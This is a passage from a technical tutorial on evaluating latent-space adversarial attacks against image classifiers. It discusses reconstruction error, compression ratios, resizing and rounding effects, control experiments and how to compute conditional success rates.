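*Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* (Hansen-Estruch, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the code has to grow with resolution, using autoencoders with blocks 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and between 4 and 64 channels. At 256 × 256 pixels, the total count of code numbers predicted PSNR and SSIM well, and whether they came from many small blocks or from fewer large ones with more channels made little difference. Below 4,096 code numbers, a compression ratio above 48, textures merged. At 512 × 512 pixels, the autoencoders needed four times as many code numbers for comparable PSNR and SSIM, an increase that an autoencoder with a fixed block size and channel count supplies automatically.

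*Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) found that 512 numbers captured almost everything in a 32 × 32 image, a ratio of 6 color values to each number in the code. With bedrooms at 128 × 128 pixels, where a code of that length would have a ratio of 96, some training methods distorted lamps and pillows or lost them completely. The two sets of images differ in content as well as size, so this only suggests that exact reconstruction gets harder at higher resolution.

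### Why almost no photograph lies exactly in a decoder's range

Suppose a decoder turns k code numbers into n pixel values, with k smaller than n. Suppose also that it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant L, two codes a distance d apart never produce images more than L · d apart. Networks built from the usual layers satisfy this condition for codes in a bounded region.

Take all codes in a cube with sides of length 1 and divide it into small cubes with sides of length δ. There are (1/δ)^k of these. The codes in one small cube are at most δ√k apart, so their images fit inside a ball of radius Lδ√k. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, which gives

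total volume ≤ constant × (1/δ)^k × δⁿ = constant × δⁿ⁻ᵏ

The total shrinks to zero as δ does, so the decoder's range has no volume in the space of all images. The four-pixel strip from the first section has k = 2 and n = 4, and its decoder's range is a plane in four-dimensional space.

Khine and colleagues prove a more precise version using the Hausdorff dimension, which extends the ordinary idea of dimension to irregular sets. They show that the decoder's range has dimension at most k. The set of differences between two decoded images has dimension at most 2k, because specifying a difference takes two codes. A decoder that ignores some of its inputs stays below both limits.

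Suppose raw images come from a continuous distribution that spreads over all n dimensions, as camera noise in every pixel would ensure. The probability that such an image lies exactly in the decoder's range is then zero at both 256 × 256 and 1024 × 1024 pixels, whether k is n − 1 or n/48. The dimension argument therefore gives no reason to think that higher resolution makes exact reconstruction harder. It also doesn't show how far an image is from its nearest reconstruction. The decoder's range can have zero volume and still pass close to every image, much as a large enough sheet of paper crumpled into a box can come within a millimetre of every point inside.

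The count of numbers in a code limits what a decoder can reconstruct only if the decoder is smooth. The strip (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7) fits in the single number 0.2497 if the decoder reads off one digit per pixel. A 256 × 256 color image with 8 bits per pixel value fits in a single number with 1,572,864 binary digits. No trained decoder behaves like this, because tiny changes to the code would cause jumps in the image. Moving from 0.2497 to 0.2500, for example, turns the strip into (0.2, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0). Some continuous curves pass through every point of a square, so continuity alone doesn't rule out such packing, and the volume argument needs the constant L.

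Computers store numbers with finite precision, so we can count images instead of measuring a volume. With 32 bits per code number, a 4,096-number code can take at most 2^131,072 values, while there are 2^1,572,864 possible 8-bit images of 256 × 256 pixels. Giving every possible image its own code would require a ratio of 4 or less. Most possible images are meaningless static, so a well-designed code could still cover ordinary photographs at a higher ratio. A low ratio doesn't guarantee exact reconstruction, since the representation autoencoder with a ratio of 1 has one of the largest errors of any current model.

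### The error that a given number of bits allows

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory connects the size of a code, in bits, with the smallest error it permits. If pixel values are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance σ², a code with R bits per pixel value can't achieve a mean squared error below

D = σ² · 2^(−2R), or equivalently R = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

Each extra bit per pixel value halves the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

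If σ = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 and the RMS error is 0.05, then D = 0.0025 and the formula gives R = ½ log₂ 25 = 2.32 bits per pixel value, or about 57 kilobytes for a 256 × 256 colour image. A code of 4,096 numbers would need 111 bits per number. Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder uses ordinary 32-bit numbers, yet its error is slightly lower than 0.05. *HiRAE* lists the autoencoder's PSNR on ImageNet as 26.9 dB, which is an RMS error of 0.045.

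A code can use fewer bits per pixel value because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Suppose two neighbours each have σ = 0.25 and a correlation of 0.95. A code can describe them by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. These have variances of 0.122 and 0.003, so they need 2.80 and 0.16 bits, an average of 1.48 bits per pixel value instead of 2.32. If the correlation rises to 0.99, the variance of the difference falls to 0.0006, which is below the permitted error. The code can then leave the difference out, and the average drops to 1.21 bits.

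Neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution because each one covers a smaller part of the same scene, so the bits needed per pixel value fall as the image grows. A code that grows with the image, keeping its ratio at 48, therefore has more bits than it needs. A code of fixed size becomes less accurate only to the extent that the larger image contains new detail. Enlarging a blurry portrait adds no detail, but a sharp 1024 × 1024 portrait may add pores and single hairs, and StyleGAN2 has only 29% more code numbers to describe them than it has at 256 × 256.

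Images made of independent pixels, which look like static, are the worst case because they have no patterns that would allow a shorter code. The table gives the lowest possible RMS error for these images if σ = 0.25 and each number in the code carries 8 usable bits. A decoder that received no code and always output the average would have an error of 0.25.

| Code | Image width | Code numbers | Pixel values per code number | Bits per pixel value | Lowest RMS error |
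|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, W+ | 256 | 7,168 | 27 | 0.29 | 0.204 |
| StyleGAN2, W+ | 1024 | 9,216 | 341 | 0.02 | 0.246 |
| 8-fold autoencoder, 4 channels | 256 | 4,096 | 48 | 0.17 | 0.223 |
| 8-fold autoencoder, 4 channels | 1024 | 65,536 | 48 | 0.17 | 0.223 |

Eight bits per code number is a reasonable assumption. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues trained the same autoencoder with 32-bit numbers and with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits, and PSNR was 26.1 dB with both. The autoencoder evidently did not use the extra digits, which helps to explain why a count of code numbers predicts the error so well. For codebook models the number of bits is known exactly, and *Flow to the Mode* (2025) compares such models only at equal bits per pixel. A codebook of 16,384 entries with one token per 16 × 16 block uses 0.055 bits per pixel at any resolution.

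### How the norms grow with image size

If an autoencoder has the same error per pixel at two resolutions, its L2 error is larger at the higher one. The L2 norm of the error is the RMS error multiplied by √n, where n is the number of colour values in the image (three per pixel). At an RMS error of 0.05, the L2 norm rises from about 22 at 256 × 256 pixels to about 89 at 1024 × 1024. Keeping the same L2 budget at the larger size therefore makes it four times as strict per pixel.

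The L∞ norm instead grows because a larger image has more chances to contain an unusually large error. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with an RMS of 0.05, the largest would typically be about 0.23 at 256 × 256 pixels and 0.26 at 1024 × 1024. Real errors cluster at edges and in small text, so the actual maximum may be much higher and depends heavily on the image.

These effects alone could make large images seem to reconstruct badly. A tester who compares L2 errors at two resolutions will see the error quadruple even if the decoder is equally accurate at both. RMS error and PSNR are based on averages over pixels, so they don't change just because an image has more pixels.

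### What the victim's resizing removes

Many classifiers accept only small images, so their software shrinks larger ones first. The classifiers that Na and colleagues attacked, for example, resized the 1024 × 1024 faces to 256 × 256. If the resizing averages each 4 × 4 block into one pixel, it also averages 16 reconstruction errors. This reduces the RMS error by a factor of √16 = 4 if the errors are independent, but not at all if they are identical, as with a slight colour shift across a cheek. If each pair of errors in a block has correlation c, averaging multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + 15c)/16, so a correlation of only 0.2 limits the reduction in RMS error to a factor of two.

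The table follows an RMS error of 0.05 through this step, again for normally distributed errors.

| Image | RMS error | L2 error | Typical largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed at 256 × 256 | 0.05 | 22.2 | 0.23 |
| Reconstructed at 1024 × 1024, before shrinking | 0.05 | 88.7 | 0.26 |
| The same after shrinking to 256 × 256, independent errors | 0.0125 | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| The same after shrinking to 256 × 256, identical errors within each block | 0.05 | 22.2 | 0.23 |

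With independent errors, the reconstruction that is four times as far from its original in L2 as the other before shrinking is only a quarter as far at the victim's input. The resizing method also matters. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel in 16 without averaging. Bilinear resizing without an anti-aliasing filter averages only the four central pixels of each block at this scale, which halves independent errors.

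Shrinking also weakens an attack's fine changes, but the smooth changes typical of decoders survive it, so the attack may make up a larger share of the total change after shrinking. A tester who wants to know what the victim reacted to should measure the attack's change and the reconstruction error at the victim's input size, using the victim's resizing method.

A tester can also use this effect by enlarging a small image before encoding it and shrinking the reconstruction afterwards. Chu, Wang and Jin (2026) did this in *Distilling Latent Manifolds* with FLUX.1's autoencoder on 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs.

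| Enlargement before encoding | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.28 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 times | 37.18 | 0.008 |
| 2 times | 41.51 | 0.006 |
| 3 times | 41.60 | 0.006 |
| 4 times | 41.71 | 0.003 |

Doubling the image's width and height cut the mean squared error by a factor of 21. Averaging independent errors over 2 × 2 blocks accounts for a factor of four. The enlarged image also gets four times as many code numbers, which lowers the ratio of original pixel values to code numbers from 12 to 3. FLUX.1's autoencoder also seems to work best on large images. Chu and colleagues trained two ordinary autoencoders from scratch, one on 128 × 128 images and one on 256 × 256, and enlarging inputs beyond 256 × 256 pixels barely improved their PSNR. This suggests that extra code numbers and averaging help little if the network has not learned to handle large images.

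The exact gain is uncertain. The starting value here is unusually low, since other tests at 256 × 256 pixels measured 31 to 33 dB for FLUX.1's autoencoder. Chu and colleagues also report a higher PSNR after halving the image than at its original size, although halving should destroy detail. The improvement is still too large for these oddities to explain easily. However, doubling the image's width and height gives an attacker four times as many code numbers to search.

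### The same autoencoder at several resolutions

Wu and colleagues ran their text images through each autoencoder at three sizes without retraining it. As before, they measured the error after returning each image to its original size. The table gives PSNR in dB.

| Autoencoder | Compression ratio | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | – | 25.40 | 29.80 | infinite |
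| FLUX.1 | 12 | 23.93 | 27.25 | 30.55 |
| VA-VAE | 24 | 21.94 | 24.07 | 27.31 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 48 | 21.69 | 24.67 | 28.60 |
| DC-AE | 96 | 20.42 | 23.24 | 27.01 |
| LlamaGen, 16-fold | codebook | 18.04 | 20.21 | 22.74 |
| OmniTokenizer, 8-fold | codebook | 14.73 | 15.00 | 15.30 |

The infinite value probably means that resizing left some images unchanged, since a single infinite PSNR makes the average infinite.

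Every model does better on larger images, partly because shrinking an image to 256 × 256 pixels destroys detail before the autoencoder receives it. If the squared errors from resizing and from the autoencoder are additive, subtracting the resizing error leaves Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder with about 24.1 dB at 256 × 256 and 26.3 dB at 512 × 512, a gain of 2.2 dB instead of 3.0. For FLUX.1, the gain drops from 3.3 to about 1.4 dB. These are estimates, because average PSNR doesn't convert exactly into average squared error, but the error per pixel still appears to be smaller at the larger size.

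*Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced DC-AE and tested it without enlarging the output again. A version with 64 × 64 blocks and 128 channels (a ratio of 96) reached a PSNR of 23.6 dB on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels and 26.2 dB at 512 × 512. This 2.6 dB gain is similar to the corrected gain for Stable Diffusion XL. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that equal ratios give comparable PSNR at both sizes, which suggests neither a gain nor a loss.

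The exceptions come mainly from training. Chen, Cai and colleagues compared two autoencoders trained on small images, one with 8 × 8 blocks and the other with 64 × 64 blocks. At 256 × 256 pixels, their reconstruction FIDs were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.50. At 1024 × 1024, the first improved to 0.19 and the second worsened to 7.40. Retraining only the layers on either side of the code with large images fixed the problem. The improvement to 0.19 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Inception network used to compute FID shrinks every image to 299 × 299 pixels, as Hansen-Estruch and colleagues point out. This shrinking averages out fine errors, much as a victim model's resizing does.

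The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* shows a more drastic failure in VTP-Large, an autoencoder built on a vision transformer. VTP-Large scores 26.9 dB on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels but only 16.5 dB on portraits about 1,000 pixels across, although its ratio is 12 at both sizes. Almost all the models tested score higher on the portraits, probably in part because of the smooth skin and blurred backgrounds. FLUX.1's autoencoder, for example, rises from 32.8 to 38.1 dB. The report doesn't explain VTP-Large's drop, but a lack of training on large images may be the cause. A tester who relied only on a score at 256 × 256 pixels would miss the failure.

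Reconstructed text can also get worse at higher resolution even when PSNR improves. In Wu and colleagues' test, the codebook model UniTok preserved 81.2% of large words at 512 × 512 pixels but only 74.3% at 1024 × 1024, while its PSNR rose from 22.5 to 24.2 dB.

### What high-compression autoencoders gain and lose

Developers of image generators have reason to want larger blocks because they reduce computation. The generators usually compare every position in the code with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of positions. A 1024 × 1024 image has 16,384 positions with 8 × 8 blocks and 1,024 with 32 × 32 blocks, so the larger blocks require 256 times fewer comparisons. "High compression" usually refers to these larger blocks, although the code as a whole may hardly shrink if the developer adds channels.

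The Qwen report's model with 32 × 32 blocks and 192 channels has a ratio of 16, close to the 12 of an ordinary autoencoder with 8 × 8 blocks and 16 channels. Its PSNR on ImageNet is within 0.2 dB of that of Wan2.1, an ordinary autoencoder. The report also applies a text recognition program to about 3,000 images of dense documents before and after reconstruction, and scores how similar the two outputs are, with 1 meaning identical text.

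| Autoencoder | Block width | Channels | Compression ratio | Text agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 16 | 128 | 6 | 0.962 |
| FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 0.955 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 16 | 64 | 12 | 0.924 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 32 | 192 | 16 | 0.856 |
| Wan2.1 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 0.802 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 32 | 128 | 24 | 0.707 |
| LTX-2 | 32 | 128 | 24 | 0.357 |
| DC-AE | 32 | 32 | 96 | 0.069 |

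The developers ran these tests themselves, and they trained their models on large numbers of documents. Even so, results can differ between codes of identical shape. The two models in the table with 32 × 32 blocks and 128 channels are 3.6 dB apart on ImageNet.

Autoencoders with large blocks are also harder to train. Chen, Cai and colleagues extended Stable Diffusion's autoencoder from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 blocks and added channels to keep the total code size constant. Reconstructions got worse, even though regrouping the numbers from the smaller blocks would have lost nothing. They recovered much of the quality by adding shortcuts that do this regrouping, so that the network only has to learn corrections to it. With 64 × 64 blocks and 128 channels, the shortcuts and other changes they made raised PSNR on 256 × 256 ImageNet images from 18.1 to 23.6 dB. In *LoopVAE*, one network can encode images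 at three block sizes, and its reconstructions are similar with 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 blocks but worse with 32 × 32 blocks.

Adding channels can also make generated pictures less realistic. With 32 × 32 blocks, a generator trained on the Qwen model's 192-channel code had an FID of 18.3, compared with 15.1 for one trained on the 128-channel code. An adversarial test that only encodes, alters and decodes a photograph doesn't need that generator, so the tester can choose the version with more channels. But the search for an attack gets little easier, because at 1024 × 1024 pixels the 192-channel code has 196,608 numbers, as many as the pixel values in a 256 × 256 colour image.

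## Measuring the effect of reconstruction before attacking

Fidelity scores help a tester choose an autoencoder, but they don't predict how reconstruction will affect a particular victim model's output. The tester can measure this by running the victim on reconstructions of unattacked images. It makes sense to do this before spending time on attacks, because a bad result is a reason to change the pipeline.

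### Four sets of images to classify

The tester starts by classifying the raw images, because classifiers make mistakes on ordinary photographs and those mistakes should not count as successful attacks. The eleven classifiers that Chen and colleagues attacked mislabelled 10.6% of the unaltered photographs on average, so if a tester counted every error, an attack that changed nothing would have the same success rate.

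The next step is to test the victim on unattacked reconstructions, which measures the errors that the pipeline causes by itself. These reconstructions need the same image size, denoising steps and text prompt as the attack, and the prompt is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues denoise each image under a prompt that names its true class, which may strengthen the features of that class. The victim could then correctly label some reconstructions of images it had originally misclassified, and this effect would not show up in a control without the prompt.

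The third set contains reconstructions from codes that the tester has changed at random, by as much as the attack changed them. Moving a code in any direction may damage the decoded image, so this control separates the effect of the attack's search from that of the size of the change. The tester can, for example, give each number in the attack's change to the code, z′ − E(x), a random sign. In the four-pixel example, the attack moved the smooth strip's code from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.23, 0.77). Random signs give four possible codes, and the victim errs on only one of them, so a random change of this size succeeds a quarter of the time.

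Real codes are much longer, so random changes should have far less effect. If a victim's score depended equally on each of 4,096 code numbers, a change with random signs would typically have 1/64 of the effect of one with every sign chosen well. If a random control caused nearly as many errors as the attack, that would suggest that the search achieved little. Random signs also make neighbouring parts of the code change in opposite directions, unlike a smooth attack. The tester can avoid this by taking the change that the attack found for a different photograph and rescaling it until the decoded image moves as far from x̂ as the attacked image did. With several random draws per image, the tester should report the average error rate, because counting an image as an error if any draw fools the victim would turn the control into a random-search attack.

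Finally, the tester saves the attacked images as 8-bit files, reloads them and classifies them again. This catches attacks that work only with pixel values an 8-bit file can't store.

The reconstruction control takes little compute, since a plain autoencoder needs only one pass through the encoder and decoder. The attack by Shaar and colleagues takes 150 optimisation steps and about 38 seconds per image on a V100 graphics card.

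### The control in Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues are among the few who publish a result for unattacked reconstructions. Their method, Latent Transfer Attack, adjusts the code to raise the surrogate's classification error. At each step, it averages that error over four copies of the decoded image, each resized at random to between 224 and 288 pixels and cropped near the centre. It does this so that the attack will still work after a victim resizes the image. Every ten steps, it smooths the change to the code with a small Gaussian filter.

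They tested the attack on nine classifiers, five convolutional networks and four vision transformers. The table shows what each part of the method contributes when ResNet-50 is the surrogate.

| Version | Average success rate | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 |
| Code optimised, no other steps | 96.8% | 19.87 |
| Optimised with random resizing and cropping | 98.1% | 19.31 |
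| Optimised with smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 |
| Optimised with resizing, cropping and smoothing | 90.3% | 22.06 |
| Full attack, including the penalty for exceeding the budget | 89.9% | 22.26 |

Reconstruction accounts for much of the distance from the original images, but it can't explain most of the classification errors. The unattacked reconstructions have about two fifths of the mean squared error of the attacked images, but only about a ninth as many classification errors. A tester who measured only the distance would have overestimated the effect of reconstruction on the labels.

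The 89.9% average slightly overstates transfer because it includes the surrogate, on which the attack always succeeds. The average over the other eight classifiers is 88.7%. The control doesn't involve a surrogate, so its 10.2% also applies to the attacks that Shaar and colleagues made with ResNet-152 and VGG-16, which averaged 92.4% and 98.4%.

The 10.2% is harder to interpret. Shaar and colleagues don't say whether their success rate includes images that the victim already mislabels in raw form, and they don't report the error rate for raw images, which would have settled the question. If the success rate does include them, reconstruction may have caused almost none of the errors. Shaar and colleagues call their photographs an ImageNet-compatible set, and Chen and colleagues found an error rate of 10.6% without reconstruction on a set with the same name, though with a partly different group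 of classifiers. If the success rate covers only images that the victim labels correctly in raw form, reconstruction makes the victim mislabel about one in ten of them.

They also conclude from the control that an attack has to optimise the code to fool the victims. But the control leaves the code as the encoder produced it, so it doesn't test the effect of random changes. The high success rates make it unlikely that random changes would work as well, but only the third control could show this directly.

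### Why subtracting the two rates is wrong

Subtracting 10.2 from 89.9 gives the wrong figure for the attack's effect (79.7%), because the victim may get the same image wrong both times, and the two totals don't show how often that happens.

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, distinguish four measures that testers often confuse:

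- Accuracy is the share of all images that the victim labels correctly after the attack.
- The fooling rate is the share of all images whose label changes, including changes from one wrong label to another.
- The attack success rate covers only images that the victim labelled correctly before the attack, and is the share that it then mislabels.
- The accidental correction rate covers only images that the victim mislabelled before the attack, and is the share that it then labels correctly.

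In one example, a classifier mistakes a pelagic cormorant for an albatross but labels it correctly after the attack. The fooling rate counts this as a successful attack.

These definitions compare the attacked image with the raw one. A latent-space attack needs the same comparison with the unattacked reconstruction. Let N be the number of test images, r the number that the victim mislabels after reconstruction, a the number it mislabels after the attack, and k the number it mislabels both times. The attack turned a − k correct labels into wrong ones, and it had N − r chances to do so:

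conditional success rate = (a − k) / (N − r)

Anyone with the label of every image can count k directly. If a paper gives only totals, k is still limited. It can't be larger than a or r, and it can't be smaller than a + r − N, because there are only N images. This gives a range:

max(0, a − r) / (N − r) ≤ conditional success rate ≤ min(a, N − r) / (N − r)

The table applies it to 1,000 images with 102 errors after reconstruction, once for a strong attack and once for a weak one.

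| Errors after the attack | Result of subtracting | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 79.7% | 88.8% to 100% |
| 150 | 4.8% | 5.3% to 16.7% |

In both cases, subtracting gives a value below the lowest possible one, because it divides by all 1,000 images, including the 102 on which the attack had no correct label to change. It also assumes that the victim still gets all 102 wrong after the attack. If the victim labelled 20 of them correctly, the weak attack would have changed 150 − 82 = 68 correct labels, or 7.6% of the 898 it could change.

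The true value is probably near the lower end of the range in most tests. An image that the victim mislabels after reconstruction is often difficult, and an attack that pushes it further from its true class will rarely correct the label. Corrections are more likely in a transfer attack, since a change that makes the surrogate's label wrong may happen to make the victim's right. If the errors after the attack were independent of those after reconstruction, the weak attack's conditional rate would be 15%, the same as its overall error rate.

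The range is about 11 percentage points wide for both attacks. This hardly matters for the strong attack, but the weak one might be three times as effective at one end of the range as at the other. Latent-SimBA, a real example, had an average error rate of 20.4% in tests by Chen and colleagues. If reconstruction alone caused an error rate of 10.6%, the same as for raw images, the attack's conditional rate would be at least 11.0%. If reconstruction caused 15%, the minimum would be 6.4%. For Latent-ZOsignSGD, with an error rate of 78.7%, the same assumptions give minimums of 76.2% and 74.9%.

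An average over several victims can also hide how weak an attack is on one of them. Latent Transfer Attack's success rate against ViT-B/16, for example, is only 71.3%. If that model had the average reconstruction error of 10.2%, its conditional rate would be between 68.0% and 79.4%. Shaar and colleagues publish the control only as an average, so the actual range is unknown. A tester should report r, and preferably k, for each victim.

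An earlier paper, *Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023), tries to correct for reconstruction and arrives at the lower end of the range. It attacks codes from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and defines a baseline accuracy, the victim's accuracy on unattacked reconstructions. The accuracy lost to the attack, divided by this baseline, equals (a − r) / (N − r). This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't clear that the published results use it. They include only one row of unattacked accuracies, labelled "Clean", and recalculating the losses shows that Zheng used it for both the latent-space and pixel attacks. The row can be right for both only if reconstruction left the accuracies unchanged, because pixel attacks need a baseline from raw images and latent-space attacks need one from reconstructions.

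Zheng also combines the accuracy loss and the loss in SSIM into one score for each attack. Zheng measures the loss in SSIM from the similarity of the unattacked reconstruction to the raw image for latent-space attacks, and from a perfect 1 for pixel attacks. The latent-space attacks score 150 to 225 and the pixel attack PGD scores 15 to 22, but part of this gap may arise because the score doesn't count the latent-space attacks' reconstruction error.

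### Why FID can't replace the control

Many papers report the FID of their attacked images but leave out unattacked reconstructions. A low FID doesn't show that the pipeline did little harm, because FID is not directly connected to the victim's labels. The attack by Chen and colleagues illustrates how uninformative FID can be.

The attack searches for a better code before the first of its five denoising steps and again after each step. In each search, it sends decoded images to the victim and uses the returned scores to adjust the code, changing each number in it by at most 0.1. With 60 queries per search, the total is at most 360 per image. The basic versions of the attack have FIDs of 57.6 to 62.7, compared with 57.8 for unaltered photographs. Lower is better, so at least one set of attacked images scores slightly better than the photographs.

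The unaltered photographs don't have an FID of zero because Chen and colleagues compare every set with reference statistics from the earlier attack DiffAttack, which evidently do not describe the same 1,000 images. With these reference statistics, an attack barely changes the FID. Raising the limit on each code change from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered the average accuracy of two victim models from 78.9% to 22.4%, but raised the FID only from 57.7 to 59.9.

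The choice of reference also makes FID values from different papers impossible to compare. DiffAttack has an FID of 65.4 in the tests by Chen and colleagues and 49.0 in those by Shaar and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Shaar and colleagues seem to measure from the raw photographs, so unaltered images would score zero and DiffAttack would be 49 points above them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, DiffAttack is fewer than 8 points above unaltered images, even though its FID looks worse.

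Zheng raises a different objection: FID is computed with the Inception network, so an attack on Inception distorts the FID score as well as changing the predicted label. This applies directly to one of the eleven models that Chen and colleagues attacked, and it could apply to others if the attacks on them transfer to Inception. Zheng extends the objection to LPIPS, mistakenly reasoning that LPIPS, like FID, compares the distributions of two sets of images, when it actually compares each image with its own original.

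Neither the paper by Chen and colleagues nor its supplement has a table row for unattacked reconstructions. The supplement compares the attacked images with the raw ones by seven measures, but every comparison combines the effects of the pipeline and the attack. In the closest substitute, they left the codes unchanged and only steered the denoising towards the victim model's second-choice class. ResNet-50 still labelled 85.2% of these images correctly, and ViT-B 88.8%. These images had gone through the whole pipeline and had also been steered towards a wrong label, so reconstruction alone probably causes few errors here. That would mean the errors under the stronger attacks come mostly from the attacks themselves.

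The pipeline may also work against the attack. In a simplified two-dimensional example with 100 samples, Chen and colleagues found that their basic attack fooled the victim only 10% of the time, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. Steering the denoising towards the second-choice class raised the success rate to 100%. A reconstruction-only control can't detect this effect because it includes no attack for the denoising to undo. To detect it, the tester has to classify the final image rather than rely on a success recorded at an intermediate step.

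### Attacks that disappear when the image is saved

A decoder returns pixel values as real numbers, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding changes each value by at most half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over a 256 × 256 colour image, this typically adds up to an L2 change of about 0.5, compared with 22 for a reconstruction error of 0.05 per value. Rounding can therefore undo an attack only if the image has barely crossed the victim model's decision boundary, the border between two labels.

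Suppose an attack on the smooth strip (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) stops at the victim's first misclassification and returns (0.249, 0.249, 0.7985, 0.7985). The third pixel exceeds the first by 0.5495, just under the threshold of 0.55, so the victim misclassifies the strip as "uniform". On the file's scale of 0 to 255, the two values are 63.495 and 203.618. Rounding turns them into 63 and 204, which raises the difference to 0.553, and the victim classifies the strip correctly again. Software that drops the fraction would store 63 and 203, a difference of 0.549, and the attack would still work. A tester therefore needs to state how the software converted the values.

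Decision-based attacks are especially easily undone by small changes to the image, because many of them search for the mislabelled image closest to the original, which lies almost on the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues used their diffusion pipeline to run one such attack, Latent-HSJA, against ResNet-50. Na and colleagues had designed the attack for StyleGAN2. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries per image, but only to 45.2% with 7,200. The additional queries had moved the images closer to the originals and the boundary, and many returned to their original class when saved as 8-bit files.

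Chen and colleagues don't give the number of images that reverted, but it may be large. Latent-HSJA starts from an image of another class and is designed to stay on the wrong side of the boundary, so nearly all of its results should fool the victim before saving. Most of the 45.2% would then be reversions. Reversions also affect the comparison with Latent-ZOsignSGD, which reduced accuracy to 20.8% with 360 queries. Latent-HSJA might have done considerably better if it had stopped slightly further from the boundary, though this would have changed each image more.

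Researchers have long known about this problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) counts an attack as successful only if it survives rounding. Its method rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and, if this weakens the attack, tries to repair it by changing one value at a time. According to the paper, rounding rarely matters for a simple attack that changes values by 0.1, but it can't be ignored when the changes are much smaller.

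Many later tools omitted this check. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools before and after converting their images' pixel values to whole numbers. Fourteen became less successful, eight of them by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst cases the success rate fell from 100% to about 10%. For ten of the fourteen, changing the tool's settings didn't help. These are old pixel attacks, so the figures don't predict how often a modern latent-space attack will fail, but they show that a tester can't assume rounding is harmless.

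An attack can include the rounding in its search and accept only images that still fool the victim once rounded. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that the rounding helps the attack. With either method, the tester should put the unattacked reconstructions through the same conversion. The files should also be saved in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression would add a second reconstruction error that could itself change the label.

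## Choosing the test images, the reference image and the label check

A published test can hide the reconstruction error, even with a reconstruction-only control, if it leaves out photographs that reconstruct badly, measures distances from the reconstruction, or does not check what the attacked image shows. All three problems arise in Latent-HSJA, the query attack that Na and colleagues run on face classifiers through StyleGAN2.

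### How Latent-HSJA selects its photographs

Latent-HSJA needs two photographs. The source is the face that the attacked image should resemble, and the target is a face from the class that the victim should report. An encoder turns them into the codes w_src and w_trg. The attack starts at w_trg and moves towards w_src, keeping only codes whose images the victim still assigns to the target class. With F as the victim, G as the generator and y_trg as the target label, its goal is

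minimise ‖w_adv − w_src‖, subject to F(G(w_adv)) = y_trg

The attack keeps the image in the target class throughout, so its success rate is 100% by design. Na and colleagues therefore report how close the attacked image comes to the source.

They also required the victim to give a photograph and its reconstruction the same label, F(x) = F(G(E(x))), and drew 100 pairs of photograph and code at random from those that met this condition. They don't report how many photographs failed. The validation set for their identity classifiers has 1,215 faces, so they could have found 100 pairs even if only a twelfth of the faces had passed.

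This filter is much stricter for identity than for gender. If reconstruction removed all the relevant information, the two gender labels would still match about half the time by chance, but with 307 identities the labels would rarely match. The filter checks only that the labels match, not that they are correct. The ResNet18 identity classifier mislabels 12.2% of the validation faces, and any of these can pass if its reconstruction gets the same wrong label. This matters little for Latent-HSJA, which has to reach a particular target label, but it would inflate the success rate of an attack where any wrong label counts as success.

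### What the filter does to a success rate

If the victim classifier labels a reconstruction correctly and the attacked image wrongly, reconstruction alone did not cause the error. Keeping only photographs whose reconstructions the classifier labels correctly is therefore a valid way to attribute errors to the attack. However, a rate measured on those photographs does not apply to all images, because the filter removes the photographs that reconstruction damages most.

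Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs and the victim labels 900 of them correctly. After reconstruction, the victim still labels 810 of those 900 correctly and mislabels the other 90. Of the 100 photographs it had already mislabelled, 70 keep the same wrong label and 30 get a different wrong one. The attack then makes the victim mislabel 486 of the 810 and corrects none of the earlier errors.

| Photographs counted | Number | Excluded | Errors after the attack | Error rate |
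|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 676 | 67.6% |
| Correct label in raw form | 900 | 100 | 576 | 64.0% |
| Same label before and after reconstruction | 880 | 120 | 556 | 63.2% |
| Correct label before and after reconstruction | 810 | 190 | 486 | 60.0% |

Only the last row is limited to errors that the attack caused, and its rate equals the conditional success rate. The row for matching labels uses Latent-HSJA's condition and includes 70 errors that the victim made on the raw photographs.

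The 60% is the rate for the 810 photographs left after 90 were excluded, not for all 900 that the victim can label. If the pipeline had reproduced those 90 exactly, the attack might have fooled the victim on any number of them, from none to all, so the rate for the 900 could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. A reader can work out this range only if the tester reports the exclusions.

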